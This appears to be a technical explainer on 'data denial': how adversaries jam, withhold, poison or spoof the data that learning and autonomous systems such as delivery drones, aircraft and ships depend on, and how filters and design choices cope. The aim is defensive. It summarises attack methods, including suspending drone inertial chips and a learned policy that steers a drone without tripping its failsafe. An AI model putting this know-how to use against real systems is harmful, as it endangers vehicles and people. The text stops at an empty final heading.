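# Data denial: how adversaries cut learning systems off from data, and how to build systems that cope

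## What data denial is and which systems it affects

Data denial means deliberately keeping a learning or autonomous system from getting data it can use. For example, suppose someone on the ground jams the satellite signals a delivery drone is using to navigate. The autopilot immediately loses the position data it needs to hold a course and find the right garden. The same data will be missing from the flight log, which the operator would have collected weeks later to improve the software that predicts wind drift. Nobody may notice that gap until long after the jamming has stopped.

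Kostopoulos (2019) points out in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that an algorithm depends on data during both training and inference. In training, a system sets its behaviour from data, as when the operator fits a wind model to ten thousand old flights. In inference, the system applies the result to fresh data, as when the drone reads its sensors and the wind model corrects the heading.

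A system's exposure to data denial depends on whether and when it learns. An autopilot that runs on hand-written rules doesn't learn, so an adversary can deny it data only in flight. A model that its makers train once and then freeze is exposed through its training set before release and through its inputs afterwards. A system that keeps learning while it works is always exposed through both its training data and its inputs, and losing data also changes how it behaves later.

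"Data denial" is not a standard term. The closest is Kostopoulos's "denial of data", which she models on the denial-of-service attack and describes as blocking legitimate users' access to data. She lists two forms, jamming and noise, but classes the deletion of training data as data poisoning. Under her scheme, the same missing flight log is denial if a jammer caused the loss and poisoning if an intruder deleted the log. Other fields have names for parts of the problem, but each name leaves something out.

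| Name | Who uses it | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Radio and navigation engineers | Anything that happens to stored data |
| Denial of service | Network-security and control engineers | Data that arrives but is useless |
| Missing data | Statisticians | The adversary: most methods assume an innocent cause |
| Sample deletion, or subtractive noise | Learning theorists | Losses while the system is running |
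| Availability attack | Machine-learning security researchers | Withholding: most of the work concerns altered or added training data |

Broadly defined, data denial means deliberately keeping a system from getting usable data by blocking, withholding or spoiling it. A channel is the route the data takes, which may be a sensor, a radio link, a training contributor, a feedback signal or a source of documents.

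### Withholding, corruption and deception

Withholding removes true data and leaves the rest unchanged. Corruption changes data or adds false data. Deception also aims to make the system accept something false and act on it. For example, a jammed drone gets no position. A drone whose receiver picks up meaningless signals gets unusable positions that jump about. A drone that locks on to a well-made counterfeit signal gets a smooth, plausible track to the wrong street. (Kostopoulos calls the meaningless signals "intentional spoofing", but navigation engineers mostly use "spoofing" for the counterfeit.) Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a military version of the counterfeit, in which an autonomous scout takes its location from a phone tower, an adversary feeds it wrong information, and the scout marks the wrong street as safe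 for soldiers.

Real attacks mix these categories. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) studies a detector that monitors the messages road vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment, looking for vehicles that send bad ones. One adversary in the paper withholds data at inference by blocking some of the fields the detector reads or injecting missing values, which the paper calls feature suppression. Another corrupts data and uses missing data to hide the changes. It waits for gaps that occur naturally in the message traffic and inserts altered values there, choosing the fields that already vary most so that the changes do not stand out.

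Withheld data leaves a visible gap, which should make withholding easier to deal with than poisoning, but the victim may not be able to tell that an adversary caused the gap. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) note that when a denial-of-service attack drops packets, an industrial controller can identify the lost samples and treat them as erasures, whereas a careful poisoning attack gives no sign of which samples are bad or that an attack took place. However, records often go missing for ordinary reasons, and the attack in *Deception by Omission* (2023) exploits this. Its adversary works where a changed value would set off an alarm, so it only removes entries, and the victim can't distinguish these gaps from ordinary ones.

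The title of that paper also shows how denial and deception can overlap. An adversary who chooses which records to withhold based on their content can deceive a learner into drawing a false conclusion from entirely true records.

### When spoiled data counts as denial

Corruption counts as a form of denial, even though the data arrives, because it can limit what a learner can do with that data. Shinohara and colleagues work out an extreme case, in which an engineer has to design a controller for a machine using only a recording of its past inputs and outputs, without a model of how the machine behaves. Part of the recording is in protected storage, but an attacker may have altered the rest in any way. The engineer knows which part is protected but not whether anyone has altered the rest.

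Take any description of the machine that fits the protected records, and use it to predict the unprotected ones. Suppose prediction and record disagree. The engineer cannot reject the description on that ground, because the attacker may have inserted precisely the difference. If a candidate model of the drone puts it 40 metres east of the depot and the record puts it 900 metres east, an attack of 860 metres reconciles the two. Every candidate survives in this way, so the unprotected records rule nothing out. In the paper's notation, with D for all the data and D<sub>S</sub> for the protected part,

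Σ(D) = Σ<sub>S</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>),

where each side is the set of possible machines consistent with the data in the brackets. It follows that the best worst-case performance any design can achieve is the same with the unprotected records as without them. An engineer who wants a guarantee may as well delete them.

Spoiled data counts as denial if the learner could do just as well without it, even when it makes the best possible use of that data.

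The proof covers linear systems and assumes no limit on the size of the attack, and both conditions matter. If the attacker is limited to 10 metres, the 900-metre record does rule out the 40-metre candidate, so the damaged data is still worth having. The result also concerns worst-case guarantees. An engineer who is content with good average performance and has reason to think attacks are rare might sensibly use the unprotected records. The loss is also not always permanent. Shinohara and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the controller can exactly reconstruct most of the spoiled recording after it has gathered enough clean live measurements.

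An adversary can also make data useless without touching it. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from a stream of data and is meant to retain what it learned before. They describe "learning blockers", manipulated data that reduces how much the model can learn from the current batch or from later ones. The model may then learn little from a later batch even if that batch is complete and correct. Tests on the current batch may well miss the damage, because it can affect batches the model has not yet processed. This is also denial by the test above, although the adversary has attacked the learner's ability to use a channel and left the channel itself open.

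### Four requirements for an autonomous system's data

Denial is one of several causes of bad data, and fog or a dirty lens can produce the same gap. In *Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR report on military autonomous systems, Holland Michel (2021) writes that the data such a system collects must be complete, relevant, accurate, and aligned with the data for which its makers developed and tested it, whether or not an adversary interferes.

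Withholding breaks completeness by definition. What it does to the other requirements is less obvious.

- **Accuracy survives.** Every record that still gets through is true, so a check that inspects records one at a time will pass all of them.
- **Relevance can fail** even while data is plentiful. The jammed drone still receives a steady flow of readings from its barometer and battery, and none of them fixes its position on the map.
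- **Alignment fails** in two ways. If the drone's makers always tested it with a satellite fix, the gap is itself a kind of input it has never met. And if the adversary removes records selectively, what remains no longer resembles the data the makers worked with, even though nobody altered it.

Corrupted data is inaccurate, and when the corruption is noise, the data also fails the relevance requirement. A good deception is inaccurate but appears to meet all four requirements, so completeness checks don't catch it.

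A companion summary by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, lists the most common data problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and a mismatch between development and deployment. These closely match the four requirements, except that the list has "low-quality" instead of "irrelevant". "Irrelevant" is the more useful word for denial, because the barometer readings are of good quality but irrelevant.

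The phrase "known unknowns" refers to failures that are sure to come but that nobody can specify in advance. In its announcement of the report, UNIDIR (2021) quotes Holland Michel calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people, an error that no test had revealed. Data denial is easier to prepare for in one respect, because an engineer can list a drone's channels before it flies and ask what happens when each one fails. The engineer still won't know when an attack will come, and usually won't know how the system will behave when two or three channels fail together.

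### Kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing. If a faulty memory card loses one flight log in fifty, whatever the log contains, the values are missing completely at random, and the operator is left with a smaller but unbiased sample.

If the drone instead skips photographs above 100 metres and its altitude is always recorded, the photographs are "missing at random", meaning that the chance of a gap depends only on values the analyst can see. The term is misleading, because a fixed altitude rule isn't random. The analyst can correct for altitude, provided some photographs from the heights in question exist for comparison.

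Now suppose that logs disappear when the wind was strong, and that the log was the only record of the wind. These values are missing not at random: the chance of a gap depends on the very thing that is gone. Writing R for the pattern of which values survive, the dividing line is whether

P(R | seen values, unseen values) = P(R | seen values).

The data are missing at random if the equation holds (the memory card is a special case). Otherwise they are missing not at random, and statisticians often call the gap non-ignorable.

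An operator generally cannot tell from the data whether a gap is natural or deliberate. A log with no wind above 8 metres a second looks the same whether the month was calm or someone deleted every gusty flight. In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, Kovuncu, Gittens and Yener (2024) start from the premise that an analyst must know the mechanism behind non-ignorable gaps to repair them, but cannot learn it from the data. An adversary can therefore design a mechanism that suits their aims. In their experiments, removing less than 20% of the values made statistically significant predictors look insignificant. Most standard repairs assume that values are missing at random, and an adversary can break that assumption by choosing which values to remove based on their content.

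### Kinds of adversary

Saying that a system withstands denial means little without specifying who the adversary is and how much data they can deny. The adversary's budget is the largest share or amount of data they can remove or change, for instance 5% of the flight logs or ten minutes of jamming per flight. Shinohara and colleagues allow an unlimited budget on the unprotected records, which is why their conclusion is so bleak.

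Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, define the main types of adversary exactly, writing the budget as η. A subtractive adversary can only delete records, up to ηn of the original n, so with a budget of 5% it can delete up to 50 of 1,000 logs. An additive adversary can only insert records, up to nη/(1 − η), so that the false ones make up at most a share η of the enlarged set. With the same budget, it can add up to 52 forgeries to 1,000 logs. A stronger adversary can replace up to ηn records with records of its choice.

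Adversaries also differ in what they can see. An oblivious adversary can change only the source of the records. For example, someone might leave a jammer running in one district for a month without knowing which flights will pass. An adaptive adversary sees the actual sample before choosing what to do. For example, an intruder might read the stored logs and delete the 50 whose loss would do the most harm.

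How much the extra knowledge helps an adversary depends on the calculation under attack. Blanc and colleagues give a deliberately contrived example: flip a fair coin many times and answer "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With a million flips, the answer is "yes" about one time in a hundred, and an oblivious adversary who biases the coin slightly barely changes that figure. An adaptive adversary can make the answer "yes" every time by counting the heads and deleting at most 99 of them.

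Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, later proved that a defender can always neutralise this advantage by collecting a larger sample. The defender lets the adversary attack the larger sample, then runs the original calculation on a random subset. The adversary cannot know which records the subset will contain, so choosing its targets carefully no longer helps. The bound they prove on the larger sample's size grows with the fourth power of the original. Ignoring constant factors, a method that needs 1,000 records against an oblivious adversary could need something like a trillion against an adaptive one. That is an upper limit, and the number actually required may be far lower, but the equivalence is theoretical, and the two adversaries remain very different for a drone operator with a few thousand logs.

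Some of the extra data needed against an adaptive adversary is unavoidable, even when the adversary can only delete. Suppose the operator wants to estimate how many addresses it serves, each equally likely to order, by counting repeats among 10,000 deliveries. A million addresses would produce about 50 repeats, and 100,000 addresses about 500. An oblivious adversary can make some addresses rarer, but repeats still occur among the others. An adaptive adversary can find the repeats and delete them. If there are 50, deleting them removes only half a percent of the data but leaves no repeats to base the estimate on. Blanc and Valiant prove more generally that, with up to N possible values, roughly √N samples are enough against oblivious deletion, while adaptive deletion raises the requirement to roughly N.

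## Finding where a system's data can be cut off

The first step in protecting a system against denial is to list every channel it depends on. For each channel, the engineer writes down who could cut it, how much they could remove (the adversary's budget), what they can see when choosing what to remove, how long the system can do without the channel, and what else carries the same information. The engineer plans for an oblivious or an adaptive adversary depending on what the adversary can see.

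### A channel table for a delivery drone

The table might look like this for the delivery drone, which has a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses).

| Channel | Who could cut it | How much they could remove | What they can see | How long the drone can cope | What else carries the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Anyone with a transmitter in range | All of it, while the drone is in range | The drone's route, at most | Seconds to minutes, as its position estimate drifts | Camera images matched to a map |
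| Inertial unit (acceleration and rotation) | A supplier who tampers with a part, or someone with a strong radio emitter nearby | All of it | An identical drone, bought to study | Seconds: in simulation, a one-second loss could bring a crash about four seconds after it began | A second unit of another make |
| Barometer (height) | A supplier who tampers with a part | All of it | An identical drone | Minutes | Satellite altitude; lidar near the ground |
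| Camera | Anyone with a bright light near the landing spot | The view in one direction | The drone's approach | Most of the flight, but not the landing | Lidar |
| Lidar | Someone who can point a laser at it | The view in one direction | The drone's approach | Most of the flight, but not the landing | Camera |
| Radio link to the operator | Someone with a jammer, or whoever runs a relay | Everything, or chosen messages | The timing of messages, and their contents if unencrypted | A whole flight, if the drone carries its route and a rule for landing | A second radio on a distant frequency |
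| Stored flight logs | An intruder or an insider | Any log they have permission to delete | Every log | Until the next retraining | Copies kept elsewhere |
| Customers' delivery reports | The customers | Their own reports | Their own deliveries | Until the next retraining | Photographs of the delivered parcels |

The time for the inertial unit comes from a simulator measurement in *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024). The other times are rough guesses, which an operator would replace with measurements made by cutting each channel on a test flight.

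Stored logs are easy to leave out of the table because losing them doesn't affect today's flight. It is just as easy to forget a contributor who stops sending training updates or a website that fills up with spoiled text.

The last column is the easiest to get wrong, because channels that look separate may share a weak point. Satellite altitude can stand in for the barometer, but not while someone is jamming the satellite signal. Airliners have the same problem on a larger scale. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports that GPS also feeds their clocks, weather radar and the system that warns of high ground, so a false signal can spread to all of them. Some crews flying at a safe height have heard the alarm to pull up. The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that he fears pilots will stop trusting the warning.

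One sensor can also depend on another through the software. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks that feed false readings to drones and cars, describes a car that uses its position to decide where in the camera image to look for traffic lights, so a wrong position can make it read the wrong light. In another case, bad inertial readings trigger a correction for movement that never happened, which blurs the camera image. Xu and colleagues look for such connections by following data from each sensor to the vehicle's final action. They traced 44 paths and found 103 possible attacks, of which earlier researchers had demonstrated only 26. The survey covers false readings, but an engineer can trace the effect of a missing reading in the same way.

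For a large organisation, the table gets very long. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told a parliamentary committee that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

### How sensors and links lose data

A satellite navigation signal travels more than 20,000 kilometres and is very weak when it arrives. Hunt compares its strength to that of a couple of light bulbs. A jammer broadcasts on the same frequencies so that the receiver can no longer pick out the satellites. The jammer's operator doesn't need access to the drone or knowledge of its software.

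A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel. Light from a bright enough source pushes the pixels it hits to their maximum value, whatever is behind the source. The camera may then shorten its exposure to compensate, which leaves the rest of the picture too dark to use. A second camera facing another way keeps working.

Strong light at a lidar's wavelength masks the reflections it measures, so the lidar reports no distance in the direction of the light. Open air gives no reflection either. If the software treats a missing reflection as free space, the drone may fly into a wall.

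Xu and colleagues leave jamming out of their survey, partly because it gives an attacker little control over where the vehicle goes and partly because it is usually easy to notice. Both points are fair for noise on a satellite frequency, but the lidar example shows that a blocked sensor isn't always easy to notice.

On a radio link, a jammer raises the noise until the receiver can't decode the messages. Signals weaken with distance, so a drone far from its operator tends to lose contact first. The jammer affects every message alike, whereas someone who controls a relay can drop particular messages and pass on the rest. Encryption hides the contents from them, but they can still learn something from a message's size and timing. A long transmission just after landing, for example, is probably the flight log.

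An adversary can also break the equipment. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, lists disabled data relays and damaged cables and satellites alongside blinded sensors and poisoned training data.

### Switching off a drone's own sensor

An adversary can also stop a sensor from working without touching the thing it measures. The inertial chips in drones are general-purpose parts that may also be used in phones or fitness trackers. They accept settings from the flight computer, including one that suspends measurement to save power. Erba and colleagues examined chips from four manufacturers and found that none verified who had sent a setting. An attacker who gets one false message onto the drone's internal wiring can therefore suspend the sensor, and it stays suspended after the attacker has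 gone. The message could come from a tampered component or from radio interference, although the researchers showed the interference method only on a bench, with a sensor wired to a small computer.

They describe the effect with a switch, γ. At time step k the sensor ought to deliver the reading y<sub>k</sub>. The flight computer instead receives

y<sub>k</sub><sup>a</sup> = (1 − γ<sub>k</sub>) y<sub>k</sub> + γ<sub>k</sub> s<sub>k</sub>,

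which is the true reading when γ<sub>k</sub> = 0 and a substitute, s<sub>k</sub>, when γ<sub>k</sub> = 1. The substitute may be a constant, random noise or the last true reading repeated, and sometimes nothing arrives at all. The attacker decides when to throw the switch but does not choose s<sub>k</sub>, whereas someone who counterfeits a satellite signal chooses the false position too.

Erba and colleagues suspended four inertial chips on three flight controllers lying on a table. One chip stopped sending data, and the software stopped estimating the board's orientation. Another returned constant values far outside the normal range, which the software accepted, estimating that the motionless board was flipping over. A third lost its acceleration readings while its rotation readings froze. The fourth returned preset values and slowed the software's estimates from 400 a second to 100. The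 researchers also suspended the sensor on a small hovering drone, and the drone crashed.

They ran ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, in its simulator to see what would happen on a longer flight. The simulated drone flew in a straight line at 50 metres and lost its true inertial data for one second. They repeated this 11 times for each kind of loss.

| What the autopilot received | When its failsafe triggered | Outcome of 11 flights | Average time from start of loss to crash |
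|---|---|---|---|
| The last reading, repeated | Every time, after 5.0 s on average | 11 landed safely | No crashes |
| A constant value | Every time, after 1.2 s | 11 crashed | 4.6 s |
| Random noise | In 3 flights, after 1.8 s on average | 8 crashed, 3 completed the mission | 5.7 s |
| Nothing | Never | 11 crashed | 4.2 s |

Cutting off the inertial data did more harm than making it noisy. The failsafe triggers when the autopilot's predictions and its sensor readings disagree for more than a second. Without inertial data the autopilot makes no new predictions, which probably explains why the failsafe never triggered. True readings came back about three seconds before the crash, but the autopilot still couldn't recover.

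When the four real chips failed, they either stopped sending data or returned preset values, and every simulated flight with either of those losses crashed. None of the chips repeated its last reading, so the safe landings are less reassuring than they look.

The researchers also trained a program to steer the simulated drone by choosing when to cut its inertial data. It learned to push the drone to the left or right of its route, sometimes by more than 30 metres, without triggering the failsafe. However, at every step the program received the drone's exact position, orientation, speed and motor speeds, which an attacker on the ground would have to estimate. With the same power to remove data, an adversary who can see very little may be able to crash a drone but may need a much better view to steer it.

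This tampering is hard to spot from the flight computer. Erba and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor that watches how the computer communicates with its sensors. The monitor missed almost all of a 60-second suspension because the computer kept requesting readings as usual. They suggest that chips should accept settings only at start-up, so a tampered drone would not take off. For existing chips, the software could regularly check that the settings are still correct.

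### Interference with aircraft

The best evidence from outside the laboratory is on satellite positioning. Latvia's state air navigation company recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). It recorded 848 from January to October 2026, about 28% fewer than in the same months of 2025. These are official figures from a single body, so the trend is probably real, but they don't show how many aircraft each case affected or for how long.

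An official count of aircraft affected by satellite navigation interference may miss most of them if it relies on crews' reports. On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the Netherlands lost satellite navigation for about twenty minutes. Seven crews bound for Schiphol reported problems to air traffic control. The tracking site GPSwise counted around fifty affected aircraft, according to ioplus' *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). The analyst John Wiseman, who also works from tracking data, put the number at about eighty, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft*. The interference also reached Belgium, where the air navigation service said it had received no reports. Dutch controllers think jamming was probably the cause, but nobody has confirmed where the signal came from.

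Incident reports from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, show 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. IATA's database of recorded flights gives an estimated 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to Business Today's *IATA sounds alert on GPS jamming spike* (2025). The recorded flights are the better guide, because they don't depend on a crew filing a report and the rate allows for changes in traffic. But they cover only the flights in the database, and a receiver can lose its signal for reasons other than an attack. Hunt cites an estimate by GPSwise's founder, Benoit Figuet, of around 900 affected flights a day worldwide.

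So far airliners have mostly coped. All seven flights landed safely at Schiphol, and Latvia's aviation authority says the interference there doesn't endanger flights. IATA (2026) counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 the year before. This rate covers accidents of every kind, so a small effect from interference could easily go unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one. Airliners can fall back on radar, inertial navigation and ground transmitters, and their crews can talk to controllers. A small delivery drone has few of these backups, so the airliners' record is poor evidence that a drone would cope.

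### Interference with ships

Figures for shipping are weaker. The National reports that Lee Willcox-Jones of Satellite Applications Catapult, a British technology centre, told the UK parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026. That is hard to reconcile with transit figures from UKMTO, the official British reporting service for merchant ships. Its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) implies only about 640 passages through the strait in total over the thirty days to early July. The count misses ships that had switched off their tracking transmitters, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The figure of 970 might be right if it includes ships at anchor or elsewhere in the Gulf.

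Commercial trackers disagree too. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* cites Starboard Maritime Intelligence's count of at least 1,000 ships with navigation trouble since 28 February, when the war with Iran began. Pole Star Global's press release *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield* reports suspicious positions for 231 of the 3,396 ships tracked from 5 March. Both companies sell maritime intelligence, so they have some interest in the problem looking serious. They also infer interference from the positions that ships broadcast, which normally come from the ship's own satellite receiver, so a ship whose captain switches off the transmitter to avoid attack can look much like one that is being jammed.

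Interference probably affected hundreds of ships, but no daily figure is reliable. By August, UKMTO was receiving fewer reports of interference than at the March peak and considered physical attack the greater concern. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has nevertheless urged ships to make sure they can navigate without GPS, which for some crews means going back to paper charts.

### Drones in Ukraine

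Many of the small drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot, and a jammer can cut both that link and the satellite signal. Kunertova writes that GPS jamming and communications blackouts already shape the fighting there. Any figure for drones lost to jamming is a rough estimate at best, because a pilot who loses the picture often can't tell whether the cause was a jammer, a bullet or a loose connector, and both armies have reasons to hide their losses.

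Both sides have adapted their drones. Some now unwind a thin optical fibre behind them as they fly. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the video as light, so a radio jammer can't disrupt either. But the drone has to carry the reel, which limits its range and payload, and the drone is lost if the fibre snags or breaks.

Other drones carry software that tracks a target in the camera image, so they can complete their approach after losing contact with the pilot. These drones need a link for less time, but they depend more on their cameras and on the images used to train the software. Smoke or camouflage may then work better against them than jamming.

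Protecting the electronics instead is difficult on a cheap aircraft. Kunertova points out that shielding adds cost and weight and reduces endurance. She recommends that NATO keep secondary ways of transmitting information and rehearse using them.

### Carefully crafted attacks and simpler ones

A more sophisticated way to hide things from AI is to alter an image or sound by an amount calculated to mislead a neural network. Researchers have published thousands of papers on this method. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested whether an army could use such attacks to hide something valuable from an enemy's sensors.

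The attacks worked well on a computer. They cut an image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data.

The researchers then took a Jeep into the high desert, attached printed patches to it and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, or about 120 metres. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection dropped almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an army would need patches at least the size of a football field to hide something from an aircraft at surveillance height.

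They add that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would let the models identify a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second. This assumes that a mistake in one frame doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in the next. Neighbouring frames look almost identical, so the models would probably miss the vehicle in many frames in a row, and it could stay hidden for longer.

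For sound, cruder methods reduced accuracy more than a crafted attack did. A speaker-recognition system correctly identified the speaker in 82% of clean Mandarin recordings. The crafted attack reduced this to 70%, while added static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the crafted attack was designed to fool transcription software. The crude changes also left traces that could help a defender pick out the altered recordings.

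A simple attack may not work for long once the defender knows about it. In a test on simulated radar images, Zhang and colleagues added the bright spots that small metal reflectors would produce on vehicles. A model's score for finding and naming the vehicles dropped from 57% to 32%, but recovered to 56% after retraining on such images.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks crafted to hide objects are less risky than the academic literature implies, and that an adversary will often have cheaper and more effective options. An engineer filling in the channel table should therefore start with jammers, bright lights and tampered parts.

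The report also recommends combining several types of sensor, since a printed patch does nothing to hide a vehicle from radar. But an extra sensor is only useful if the software keeps its data. Zhang and colleagues discuss a case that involved no adversary, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which could have helped predict her path.

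Events since 2022 mostly support RAND's main conclusion. The interference over Latvia and the Netherlands required only radio transmitters. Kunertova also finds that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, although her study relies on interviews, scenarios and a workshop rather than tests of systems.

Erba's attack, which suspends a drone's inertial chips, is harder to fit into RAND's account. Zhang and colleagues expected an attacker either to alter the object under observation or to break into the defender's network. Erba's attacker does neither, and needs detailed knowledge of the drone's hardware but no knowledge of any neural network. Crafted audio attacks were also improving when RAND published. The report cites a newer method that succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, though only in quiet laboratories with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

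The result of the Jeep test also depends on height. The patches did confuse the models at 100 feet and below, where delivery drones land and attack drones with onboard guidance close in on their targets. For drones like these, the RAND experiment is a reason to take patches seriously. All three of its models used a detection design from 2015, so an operator would have to repeat the test at landing height with the model the drone carries.

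## Keeping track and control through an outage

A drone that loses its satellite signal can still estimate where it is from its last known position, its speed and its heading. The estimate gets worse every second until a new measurement arrives. How much data the drone can safely lose depends on how fast its errors grow between measurements and on how the losses are spaced.

### Predicting and correcting

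Most autopilots make this estimate with some version of the Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and correction. It predicts by carrying the last estimate forward with a model of how the drone moves. When a measurement arrives, it corrects the prediction by moving it part of the way towards the measurement. How far it moves depends on the variance of the prediction, meaning its expected squared error, which the filter calculates at each step. The correction covers almost the whole distance when the prediction is poor and the measurement is precise, and very little of it when the prediction is good and the measurement is noisy.

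The simplest case has a single number to track, such as the lean of a pole balanced on a cart. From one step to the next the lean changes as

x<sub>k+1</sub> = a x<sub>k</sub> + w<sub>k</sub>,

where a is the growth factor and w<sub>k</sub> is a random disturbance with variance Q. When a is above 1, errors in the estimate grow on their own, because a pole that leans slightly further than the estimate will also fall faster than predicted. Let R be the variance of the sensor's noise and P<sub>k</sub> the variance of the prediction for step k. The variance of the next prediction is

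P<sub>k+1</sub> = a² P<sub>k</sub>R/(P<sub>k</sub> + R) + Q if the measurement arrives, and

P<sub>k+1</sub> = a² P<sub>k</sub> + Q if it doesn't.

The fraction in the first line is always smaller than R, so even after a long outage, a single measurement is enough to correct the estimate, as long as the pole hasn't fallen.

The second line is also the best that any filter can do. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) treats a lost measurement as one with infinite noise, and shows that the filter should then keep predicting. This assumes that the filter can tell which measurements are missing. That holds for a jammed satellite receiver, but not for the inertial chip in Erba's tests, which kept returning constant values while suspended.

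### How many random losses a filter can stand

Suppose each measurement arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. Averaging the two lines above gives a lower and an upper limit on the next expected variance:

(1 − λ)a² E[P<sub>k</sub>] + Q ≤ E[P<sub>k+1</sub>] ≤ (1 − λ)a² E[P<sub>k</sub>] + Q + λa²R.

Both limits multiply the previous value by (1 − λ)a². If that product is below 1, the expected variance stays bounded. If it is 1 or more, the expected variance grows without limit. The filter therefore needs

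λ > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.25 the threshold is 0.36, so the filter can lose almost 64% of its measurements. The formula does not include the sensor's noise, so a less noisy sensor won't help a filter that is below the threshold.

A filter isn't much use either when the arrival rate is only just above the threshold. With Q = 1 and near-perfect measurements, the long-run average variance is 1.2 when 90% of measurements arrive, 4.6 at 50%, 16 at 40% and 64 at 37%.

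Some simple filters save computation by always moving their estimate the same fraction of the way towards a measurement. Sinopoli and colleagues show that this raises the share of measurements that must arrive. In their example, with a = 1.25, Q = 1 and R = 2.5, a filter whose fixed correction suits a system with no losses needs about 45% of measurements to arrive instead of 36%.

The formula is exact for a single number and for systems in which only one component runs away. For other systems, Sinopoli and colleagues give lower and upper limits on the threshold, which may not be close together. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) later calculated the exact value for a much wider class of linear systems.

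The estimate can still be useful below the threshold. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in a paper whose title also begins *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, show that the variance settles into a stable pattern at any arrival rate above zero. The average variance is infinite because rare, very long runs of losses produce enormous errors. The threshold also depends on the measure of error. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) finds that the expected size of the error, without squaring, stays bounded if λ > 1 − 1/a, which is only 0.2 in this example. An operator who cares about rare disasters should use the stricter threshold for squared error.

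### Why bunched losses do more harm

The threshold assumes that losses are independent, but a jammer has no reason to make them so. The table shows how the prediction in the same example changes when the filter misses several measurements in a row, again with Q = 1 and near-perfect measurements.

| Measurements missed in a row | Variance of the prediction | Typical error (square root of the variance) |
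|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 239 | 15.5 |

Suppose an adversary has a budget of ten losses in 100 steps. If the losses are spread well apart, the variance never exceeds 2.56 and averages about 1.2. If they are consecutive, it peaks at 239 and averages about 7.3. Both cases lose 10% of the data, far less than the 64% that the threshold seems to allow. With independent losses at a 10% rate, a run of ten starting from a given step would occur about once in ten billion tries. An adversary can cause such a run on purpose, so the budget in the channel table should include the longest unbroken outage as well as the total losses.

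Ordinary radio losses come in bunches too, because fading or congestion lasts for a while. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, model this with two probabilities. A working link fails at the next step with probability p, and a failed link recovers with probability q. For a single number, the expected variance stays bounded if and only if

a²(1 − q) < 1.

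With a = 1.25, q has to be above 0.36, so outages must last less than about 2.8 steps on average. The failure rate p doesn't affect this condition. A link with p = 0.01 and q = 0.2 loses only 5% of measurements in the long run, but the expected variance is infinite because an average outage lasts five steps. A link with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 loses 55% but meets the condition, because its average outage lasts two steps.

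When the filter tracks several linked quantities, p can also matter, because the filter may need more than one measurement to recover. In a three-quantity example with q = 0.5, Wu and colleagues prove that the variance stays bounded for p up to 0.465, but it diverges in their simulation at p = 0.99.

These examples all have a growth factor above 1, but the error in a drone's position usually grows more slowly. If random gusts add new error and nothing amplifies the existing error, a = 1, and ten missed fixes raise the variance from 1 to 11 instead of 239. The threshold is then zero, so even occasional fixes keep the average error finite, although it may still be too large for the drone to find the right garden.

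### Outages that follow no pattern

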